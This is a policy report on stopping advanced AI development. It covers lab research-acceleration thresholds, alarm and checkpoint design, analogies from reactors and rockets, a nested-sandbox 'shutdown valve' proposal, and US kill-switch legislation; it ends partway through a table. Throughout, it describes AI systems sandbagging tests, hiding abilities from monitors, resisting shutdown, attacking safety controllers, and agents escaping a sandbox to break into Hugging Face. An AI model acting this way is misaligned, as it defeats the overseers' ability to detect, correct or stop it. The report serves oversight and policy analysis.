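AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research, and a trigger can be based on how much of that research the models do. The worry is that each model helps build the next one sooner, leaving less time to check it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets one threshold at the point where agents automate most of a laboratory's research, meaning that the laboratory would lose more by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Another applies to agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities,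 such as the power to kill tens of millions of people, within about a year, with only a handful of human helpers and less than 100 times the computation that frontier developers use for training.

Nobody will try the layoff experiment, but OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher would trade 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. OpenAI also estimated that in October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

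Anthropic's threshold is based on the pace of its research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company drew the line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) To find out how close Anthropic was, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining its internal data. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it, so a trigger based on computation would have missed the change.

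Outsiders can't fully check these figures. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and much of that evidence was ambiguous.

Staff impressions are a poor substitute for measurements of progress. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as normal, far above the measured gain in progress. Both figures could be right, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a real fourfold speedup in labour would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for basing an earlier finding of low risk partly on a staff survey that was too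 small and coarse to support it.

Anthropic took months to decide whether it had crossed its own threshold. In an August risk report, it said its models had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that put its newest model, Mythos 5.2, below the threshold. The next day, in a securities filing, it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models".

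Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. Still, nearly four months had passed since 15 July, and in that time a developer working at double speed makes as much progress as it used to make in nearly eight. Crossing the line required stronger security and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, but it did not require a stop.

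IFP wanted to make this kind of threshold more useful to governments. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research, without saying what pacing would involve. IFP proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest automated research and encouraging companies that exceed one to move chips and staff to safety work, defences or new products. Its illustrative thresholds include a given rate of improvement from one model to the next on tests that models have not yet mastered, and an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used encryption method. Crossing a threshold would prompt officials to consider moving resources, not to order a halt.

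| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "critical" level for self-improvement, April 2025 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Two years of progress in one | Stronger security and internal monitoring |
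| Clymer and colleagues on research automation | Losing the agents would hurt more than losing half the researchers | Developers should understand how their systems are trained and tested, and detect misuse of computing power |
| Clymer and colleagues on rapid improvement | Agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year | Developers should tell their governments and secure their software |
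| IFP on automated research | Not yet set | Officials consider moving resources to safer work |

Only OpenAI's threshold leads to a halt, and its measure of speed is very slow to detect acceleration. At five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make fifteen months' worth of progress in three months before it had to stop. Under its 2025 framework, the company could also relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", which also describes most of the other thresholds in the table. Google DeepMind has thresholds for research automation and acceleration too, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google listed both as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon.

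### How many alarms would be real

Any trigger that relies on imperfect tests will sometimes stop safe work. Suppose 1% of checks involve real danger, and a test catches 90% of those dangers but also raises a false alarm in 5% of safe checks. In 10,000 checks, the test would catch 90 of the 100 real dangers and raise 495 false alarms in the 9,900 safe checks. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be real.

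There are 5.5 false alarms for each real one, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if a justified stop prevents more than 5.5 times the damage that a needless one causes. An hour's pause easily meets that condition, but ending a project worth billions may not. It therefore makes sense for the controller to answer the first alarm with a short pause and ask for better evidence before doing anything more drastic.

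Combining tests is one way to get that evidence. Suppose a stop requires alarms from at least two of three independent tests, each as accurate as before. The chance of catching a danger rises from 90% to (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) + 0.9³, or 97.2%. The chance of a false alarm falls from 5% to (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Out of 10,000 checks, the tests would now raise about 97 real alarms and 72 false ones, so about 58% of alarms would be real.

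These gains depend on the tests being independent, but three tests of one model are not independent. All three examine the same weights, and often the same team runs them with the same methods for drawing out its abilities. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms can pass all three. A fault in the test environment can make harmless behaviour look suspicious in all three. If half of each test's errors came from causes shared by all three tests, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 58% to about 26%. If every error had a shared cause, three tests would be no better than one. A second check is more useful when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as network records or the model's internal activity, and when people outside the developer carry it out.

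Nobody knows the real rates, and they will not stay the same. If danger were present at 10% of checks, two-thirds of the single test's alarms would be real. Staff who had learned to dismiss alarms while models were fairly harmless would then usually be wrong to dismiss them.

### Alarms and checkpoints

An alarm interrupts work that would otherwise continue. A checkpoint is a default-stop rule, under which work stops at a set stage and continues only if someone formally approves it. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. Inconclusive tests don't set off an alarm, so the project continues, but at a checkpoint it has to wait.

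Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four checkpoints in the life of each model:

1. Before pre-training, the main training run, once the plans are final.
2. After pre-training, before the further training that shapes how the model behaves.
3. Before staff use the model internally. The approval can cover some uses and exclude others.
4. Before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

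At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case to the project's board, which could let the work proceed only by a supermajority vote. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't give a figure, but under a two-thirds rule, four members of a nine-person board could block a model that the other five wanted. The team would have to show that the risk was below a limit set by the board. She compares this with nuclear regulation in the US, where reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. An AI team might rely on a thorough understanding of the model's internal workings or on a mathematical proof. It would also have to explain how it would respond if a danger emerged after internal use began.

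Since nobody can yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, a strict board would often have to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A checkpoint is stronger than an alarm because it puts the burden of proof on the project, but a project in a hurry would resist it for the same reason. She worries that leaders with inconclusive tests and a rival close behind would tolerate some risk of catastrophe, which is one reason for requiring a supermajority.

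In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legal checkpoints. Under his proposal, as Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step.

However, problems can arise between checkpoints. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, when none of the four checkpoints would necessarily have been due. A good checkpoint before training might have caught the faulty sandbox, but if it missed the fault, only an alarm could have stopped the agents.

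### Automatic stops in reactors, plants and rockets

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down automatically, which engineers call a trip. The system constantly measures quantities such as the rate of the chain reaction and the pressure and temperature of the coolant. Several separate sensors, often four, check each quantity against a fixed limit. When two of the four show that the limit has been passed, the system cuts the power that holds up the control rods. In a common type of reactor, the rods then drop into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure also releases the rods, so many faults in the system shut the reactor down instead of preventing a shutdown.

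False alarms became rarer with experience. A typical American reactor had several unplanned trips a year in the early 1980s and now averages fewer than one. But redundant equipment can still fail from a common cause. In February 1983 the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signalled a trip, but the reactor did not shut down. Either of two circuit breakers could have shut it down alone, but both had stuck after poor maintenance. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. Operators can also disable automatic protections, as they did with several at Chernobyl in 1986 so that they could complete a test.

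Chemical plants and refineries normally keep their safety controllers separate from the computers that run the process, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. Many use the two-out-of-three vote described above, because a needless shutdown is expensive. In August 2017 the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. Investigators found that hackers had planted malware in the controllers, and that a mistake in the attack had apparently caused the shutdown. An AI system that could hack and acted to avoid being shut down might also attack the safety controllers meant to stop it.

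Rocket launches come closest to the choice an AI controller would face, because stopping one destroys what people have paid for. At American launch sites, a safety officer traditionally tracks where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point crosses a line drawn before the launch, the officer sends a radio signal that sets off explosives on board. The officer works for the launch range, not the rocket's owner.

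On 22 July 1962 a range safety officer destroyed the rocket carrying Mariner 1, NASA's first probe to Venus, 293 seconds after launch. The rocket had veered off course towards areas where it might have hurt people. If the officer had waited about six more seconds, the upper stage would have separated and the officer could no longer have destroyed it. The spacecraft had cost about $18.5 million.

Automatic systems have taken equally costly actions. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5, in June 1996, a software error threw the rocket off course after about 37 seconds. The rocket, which was carrying four scientific satellites, began to break up, and its self-destruct system fired. Since 2017 SpaceX has flown rockets whose onboard computers determine whether to destroy them, using rules that engineers load before launch. Those systems are imperfect too. On Starship's first full test flight,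 in April 2023, the explosives fired, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds.

AI developers lack much of what makes shutdown systems for reactors and rockets work. Reactor engineers know the temperature at which fuel starts to fail, and launch controllers can calculate where a rocket will land from its speed and position. Nobody can calculate from a test score how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. Operators have also learned from thousands of reactor shutdowns and rocket launches, whereas AI companies have ordered only a few serious stops. Models, unlike rockets, can behave differently because they are being monitored.

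Some of the methods would still carry over. An AI facility could appoint a safety officer who does not report to the project's managers, set its limits before work starts and practise stopping. It could also choose triggers that can be measured more directly, as temperature and pressure can. In an air-gapped building, any traffic to an outside network is a violation, and so is a large computation that nobody scheduled. An automatic stop is much better suited to those events than to a disputed estimate of research speed.

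### When a trigger comes too late

Besides hiding its abilities, an AI system might resist being shut down, a possibility considered in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026). Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on. In an example from Stuart Russell, a machine told to fetch coffee can't fetch it once switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would disable its off switch first. By the time a system is capable enough to set off a capability trigger, it may therefore also be capable enough to prevent its own shutdown.

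Conitzer explores an odd proposal, which other researchers had also suggested, to make being switched off the system's main goal and useful work its second choice. A system too weak to reach the switch would do the work, while a dangerously capable one would reach the switch and turn itself off.

The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a system that breaks out of it finds a simple, reliable off switch. The outer one is as strong as possible. For each dangerous ability, the designers include a way out of the inner sandbox that is easier than the dangerous act. They might set up a public web page, tell the system about it, and shut the system down as soon as anyone visits. A system that gained free access to the web would have no reason to use it for anything else first. To catch a system that could manipulate people, designers might add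 puzzles about what other people are thinking. The system should be able to solve these before it could manipulate its overseers.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to work. Take any dangerous level of capability, *c*. There must be a level *a*, lower in every respect, that meets four conditions:

- A system at level *a* or above can break out of the inner sandbox.
- At some point developers build a system *b*, between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
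- That system immediately breaks out and presses the switch.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a system at level *c*, because developers would first have to build *b*, which would switch itself off, and they would then stop. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but Conitzer himself calls them rather strong, and each is open to a serious objection.

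Designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability, because a system could become dangerous without finding a way to escape containment. Progress would also have to come in small steps, with time to evaluate each system before the next. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which makes this harder. If evaluations take as long as before, models will advance about twice as far during each one.

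The third condition looks weakest today. Developers cannot directly give a system a goal; they train it and hope that it has learned the right one. Current models do not reliably follow plain instructions, as the July break-in showed. A system told to shut down might delay until it had finished its other work, because earlier training had taught it to complete every task. It might also pursue shutdown too thoroughly. Conitzer imagines a system that creates other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off, or that blows up the world. He suggests making the switch the system's preferred way to shut down and penalising side effects, but nobody yet knows how to define a side effect precisely.

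One practical objection is that a system might spend time looking for the switch instead of working, although Conitzer expects developers could train it to stop after a short search. A worse possibility is that a society comes to depend on a system that has not found the switch, and the system later finds it. He therefore prefers puzzles that a system solves either immediately or never.

He offers the idea as one safeguard among several. The decoy web page may be more useful than the goal of being shut down. Security teams already plant files and accounts that no legitimate user would touch, and a page like this could trigger an alarm even if the system did not have that goal, provided it did not know about the trap.

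The last condition depends on people. After the valve had opened once, a company might decide that the ability involved was harmless and make the switch harder to reach. Each time this happened, a more capable system would be left running. Conitzer accepts that restarting could be reasonable after careful study, but if developers just strengthened the inner sandbox and went ahead, the safeguard would have been pointless. He notes that the same is true of any approach that relies on shutting down AI when people detect something alarming.

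## Who could order a stop

A technician, a company's board, a government minister or a group of states could decide whether an alarm justifies a stop. The people closest to a model will usually notice trouble first, but they work for the organisation that wants the model finished. Outsiders who can overrule that organisation learn about the trouble later, and may have their own reasons for using or not using that power.

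### Inside the project

In a government-run project, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technician start a halt. Her scheme works in stages:

1. A technician who suspects an extreme and imminent danger tells a duty officer, who stops the training run. Nobody else has to agree.
2. The technician justifies the halt to the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams, for instance within an hour.
3. If the threat looks credible, the matter goes to the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
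4. The board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause.

Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and stay away from the model while on duty, so that it could not talk them out of ordering a stop. The President could also order an immediate halt, for example in a diplomatic crisis that the technicians knew nothing about. That order would go through the duty officer too, so one absent or bribed officer could prevent a halt no matter who ordered it. A deputy with the same powers would guard against this at little expense.

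The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and a law passed by Congress would give the board's decisions legal force. Without that law, a president who wanted the work to continue could ignore the board. Even with it, a president who had the power to dismiss members could keep replacing them until the board voted to let the work continue.

The scheme does not settle what happens if the senior people cannot agree. Extending a pause requires approval from increasingly senior people, which implies that the pause lapses without it. But Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the technical team to present a safety case before training resumes, which implies that the pause continues until the team has done so. Giving priority to the safety case would be safer, because training would then stay paused if a board met late or split evenly.

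Much of this comes from industries where stopping work is routine. Any worker on a Toyota production line who spots a defect can pull a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of its section. Builders and manufacturers often give employees stop-work authority, the right to refuse dangerous work without punishment. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that this protection does not extend to someone who halts a whole project.

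These precedents are better evidence for letting junior staff speak up than for letting them stop a frontier training run. Anyone can see a defective car door, but a technician who suspects that a model is deceiving its overseers may have no evidence to show others within an hour.

A slower procedure suits suspicions of that kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, lets staff file a "differing professional opinion", which three reviewers then examine. Ideally the reviewers are experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this to the channels at some other agencies, where leaders have to receive a complaint but need not resolve it. In her version, the dissenter could stay anonymous by having a representative present the case, and could appeal the decision.

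Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using reporting channels. US law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Urgent warnings need a faster route. Since 1959, the US government has used a system called CRITIC to alert the President and other top officials to imminent threats. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department practises with simulated messages that should arrive in under ten minutes, and an AI project could run similar drills.

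If everyone can start a halt, so can a foreign agent or an employee who wants the project to fail. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the damage by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. If 500 people each started one needless hour-long halt every five years, the project would lose 100 hours a year, a little over 1% of its running time. A saboteur could do more damage by starting halts repeatedly, so the project would need a rule for people whose alarms keep proving groundless. That rule would also discourage honest staff from raising alarms.

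Her alternative is to let technicians request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. This would thwart saboteurs, but it would be too slow if a model could improve itself beyond human control within minutes or hours, a possibility she considers speculative but not refuted. The one-hour halt seems the better choice, because the disruption would be small and fairly predictable. It would also have helped OpenAI on 27 June, because any technician who disagreed with the on-call staff could have stopped the hacking test before arguing about it.

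A company could adopt the lower half of this scheme immediately. But the executives and directors who would make the final decision lose money during every pause, so several American politicians want someone outside the company to have control.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed plan for government control is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so drafting began before the public knew of the incident.

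The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to outside customers and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model answering requests, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

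The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. First the secretary would have to determine that at least one of these things had happened:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- A system's unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
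- A system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill defines as loss of control.

The order must be proportionate, so it could start with a measure milder than a full shutdown. The company would carry it out, and officials would check that it had done so. Homeland Security would get no direct access to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

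A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of receiving it. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely qualified would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the larger fine would be ruinous. One that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more than the maximum fine each day, and might decide it could afford to defy an order. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

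The bill is a poor fit for the high-risk projects in this report's earlier proposals. It would not cover a sealed facility with no customers, whether a company or the government runs it. The secretary could widen the definition of a covered company by regulation, taking national security into account. But the listed powers concern models in use, and it is unclear whether an order to "shut down" a technology would apply to an unfinished training run. An order could not amount to termination, because the company would have to preserve the weights.

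The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults, and the bill counts it only if it takes place in a controlled environment. The bill does not define other structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could claim the exemption. Officials could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of a controlled environment. That seems right, but a law prompted by rogue agents should not leave the point open to argument. The secretary's power to update definitions does not cover this one.

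### Other federal bills

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut down a model with its developer. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the US to include a kill switch that the company controls, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

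Kennedy's approach avoids giving ministers a new power over private companies. It also leaves the decision to stop with the company, as in July, when OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but did not know that it needed to. A required switch would help a company that wants to stop and can't, which has not been the main problem so far.

Under the Frontier Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The power could therefore be used before any incident occurred. Independent organisations would assess the companies, which would give officials some evidence to act on, but someone would still have to decide which risks were imminent.

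Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, propose the only bill covered here that comes close to termination. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, described in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), would pause development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Companies would need a federal charter. Those that broke the ban could lose their charter and have to surrender their technology for destruction, and executives could spend up to 20 years in prison. Because the pause would apply to the whole industry by default, nobody would have to recognise an emergency in time. A government that disliked AI could also extend the pause by failing to staff the department.

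| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Grounds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A listed incident has happened | Introduced in the House in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate; Kean introduced a House bill |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, with an updated version in November |
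| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Sponsors published an outline in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress through the ban itself, then a new department | Work stops by default | Unveiled in September |
| California's recommendations | State government | An emergency | Published in November for the legislature to take up |

None of the federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

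### California's change of course

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully, which included stopping the training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

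Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using the model for something risky. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to the federal Kill Switch Act, whose definition also starts from $100 million in computing costs, although the secretary must consider capabilities when updating it.

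In September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to examine how California could persuade or oblige developers of the most advanced models to build emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). The order does not by itself require any company to build one.

The state published its recommendations on 18 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists independent testing during and after training, verified plans for containing risks, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on these measures from January 2027.

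Much of the American AI industry is based in California, so a state power to stop development would matter. It could also overlap with a federal power, since the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe their bill as a minimum that states may exceed. Either government could then stop a model that the other considered safe. This would protect against one government ignoring a danger, but it would also give both the opportunity to misuse the power. It is unclear from the outlines whether a company could restart if only one government lifted its order.

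### The dispute over a government switch

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act argue that companies are deploying increasingly capable models and agents, and that the government needs a lawful way to stop them. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, they say 86% of voters support a guaranteed shutdown capability. They also point out that the government restricted two developers' models in 2026 without a law designed for the purpose, and they call export control law an awkward tool for this.

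Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it turns off and when it is justified. This is true of the bills taken together, since they name different controllers and cover different activities. The Kill Switch Act by itself is fairly clear about who gives the order, and its main weakness is that it leaves unclear when the order is justified.

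**Unclear thresholds.** The Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million is at least measurable, although it may take months to establish that a model caused the harm. The definition of loss of control is much looser. Models often pursue unintended goals in small ways, as a coding agent arguably does when it edits a test in order to pass it. The bill gives examples, such as a model subverting a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but they don't limit the definition. California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are even vaguer. Bureau of AI notes that whoever holds these powers would have to decide under pressure what evidence is good enough.

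Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a precise list would miss dangers that nobody had foreseen. A law could list a few acts that always justify a brief stop and set a broader standard for longer stops. Officials would then need little judgement in the first few days, when they know least.

A loose standard for ordering a stop lets a government punish a company it dislikes. The President can fire the homeland security secretary and both of the officials whom the Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consult. The company would appeal first to the official who issued the order, and its model would stay off while a court considered the case. Even if the company won, it could permanently lose customers after a few weeks offline. The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline.

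Officials could also misuse the power by choosing not to use it, because the bill permits the secretary to act but does not require it. A well-connected company might escape an order that a rival would receive. WLRN reports that in September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". A secretary who answers to a president with that view would be slow to order a costly shutdown on uncertain evidence.

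Leaving the law as it is would not remove the risk of misuse. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's subsequent argument that the government already has enormous power over frontier AI, but no coherent legal framework determines when it may use that power. This is the strongest point in the sponsors' favour, because a statute at least requires a finding, a proportionate response and a report, all of which a court can examine.

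The bill could improve on this by, for example, having an order expire after two weeks unless a judge confirmed it. Developers would then have some incentive to wait out the two weeks without fixing anything, so the judge should ask whether the danger had passed as well as whether the order had been lawful.

Shutting down an AI system could harm the people who depend on it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Gary Barlet of Illumio, a security company, told ITPro that businesses could lose workflows overnight if a model became unavailable. Small firms might suffer most, because they are more likely to rely on a single model. As the economy depends more on AI, a shutdown over a false alarm does more damage, and it becomes harder for any controller to order one.

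The Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring Homeland Security, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. After the July break-in, OpenAI had to withdraw a whole family of research models because they shared a fault.

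The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a more extreme claim in its title. A required switch could do harm, and a critic quoted by Computer Weekly warns that criminals might steal it, fake an order or hold it for ransom. But the bill would not create a single switch for the whole industry, and a company can guard against forged orders by confirming them through a separate channel. These risks are reasons to design the switch carefully, but they would justify having no switch only if the danger from the switch were greater than the danger from a rogue model. Companies can already turn off their own models, so much of the added risk comes from the channel through which the government would send its orders.

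### Between states

A national controller's orders apply only within its own borders. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The quotation in the title continues "created in the US", which is the problem for any country that hosts few of the leading developers. It could cut off its own residents' access to a model and still face the effects of whatever the model did elsewhere.

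*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes that companies and governments each have a kill switch and that states share a third. If a leader had evidence that systems trained with a certain amount of computing power were catastrophically dangerous, they would tell other leaders, and all of them would turn off systems trained with a similar amount. The model for this is the hotline that the US and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which operators test every hour.

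ControlAI proposes testing the AI switch with a drill every six months. All advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes, and anyone who failed to comply would face penalties. Ten minutes of downtime a year is worth accepting to find out which hospitals and power companies have no backup. A drill would also show whether operators could reach every copy they knew about. It would be poor practice for the leaders, because a scheduled exercise doesn't require anyone to weigh doubtful evidence or trust a rival's word.

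In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty meant to avoid the need for such decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the US and China ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order had required companies to notify the government. Members would also track AI chips, check how owners used them and prohibit research that advanced towards superintelligence.

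This treaty would stop riskier work in advance, so nobody would have to order a stop in a crisis. Leaders would instead have to agree to let that work resume, which is safer than needing agreement to stop it. The limit is low enough to halt frontier development outright, so governments would have to accept that halt before seeing a disaster. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will does not exist.

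MIRI's draft provides for protective action, including sabotage or force as a last resort, against a state that pursues superintelligence anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would do this even without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect any great power to act against a rival's project to build AI that could dominate it, first by spying on the project, then by disrupting it with cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing the data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter states from racing to superintelligence.

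One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a missile launch is visible and unambiguous, while a foreign government would have to judge from outside how close a training run was to producing a decisive capability. Even people with access to Anthropic's internal data disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own research threshold. A rival that guessed wrong might attack a harmless project and start a war, or wait too long to act.

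A sealed national facility would make this judgement harder because outsiders could see less, and it would give an attacker one obvious target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore recommend that states make their red lines clear and build data centres far from cities. Inspections would also help, if governments could agree on them.

Relying on sabotage to stop dangerous projects leaves the decision to the country that would gain the most from stopping a safe one. The project's leaders would have reason to dismiss that country's warnings as self-interested, and to hide or hurry their work. An attack would also achieve less than its planners hoped if the owner had kept a copy of the weights elsewhere, because the work could resume after repairs.

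## How a stop would be carried out

An order to stop an AI system has no effect until somebody changes something on a computer, a network or a power supply. In June 2026, for example, the US government wanted Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic source, officials telephoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic did not comply. At about 5:30 p.m. it received a letter putting the models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

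The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the security bypass that worried officials.

The four and a half hours between the letter and the loss of access are a useful benchmark for an easy case. Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed the order while disputing it, and the models did nothing to prevent their withdrawal.

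### The ladder of interventions

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, arranges the ways of stopping an out-of-control system in six steps. Cutting the power is the last step because it costs the most and is the least precise.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
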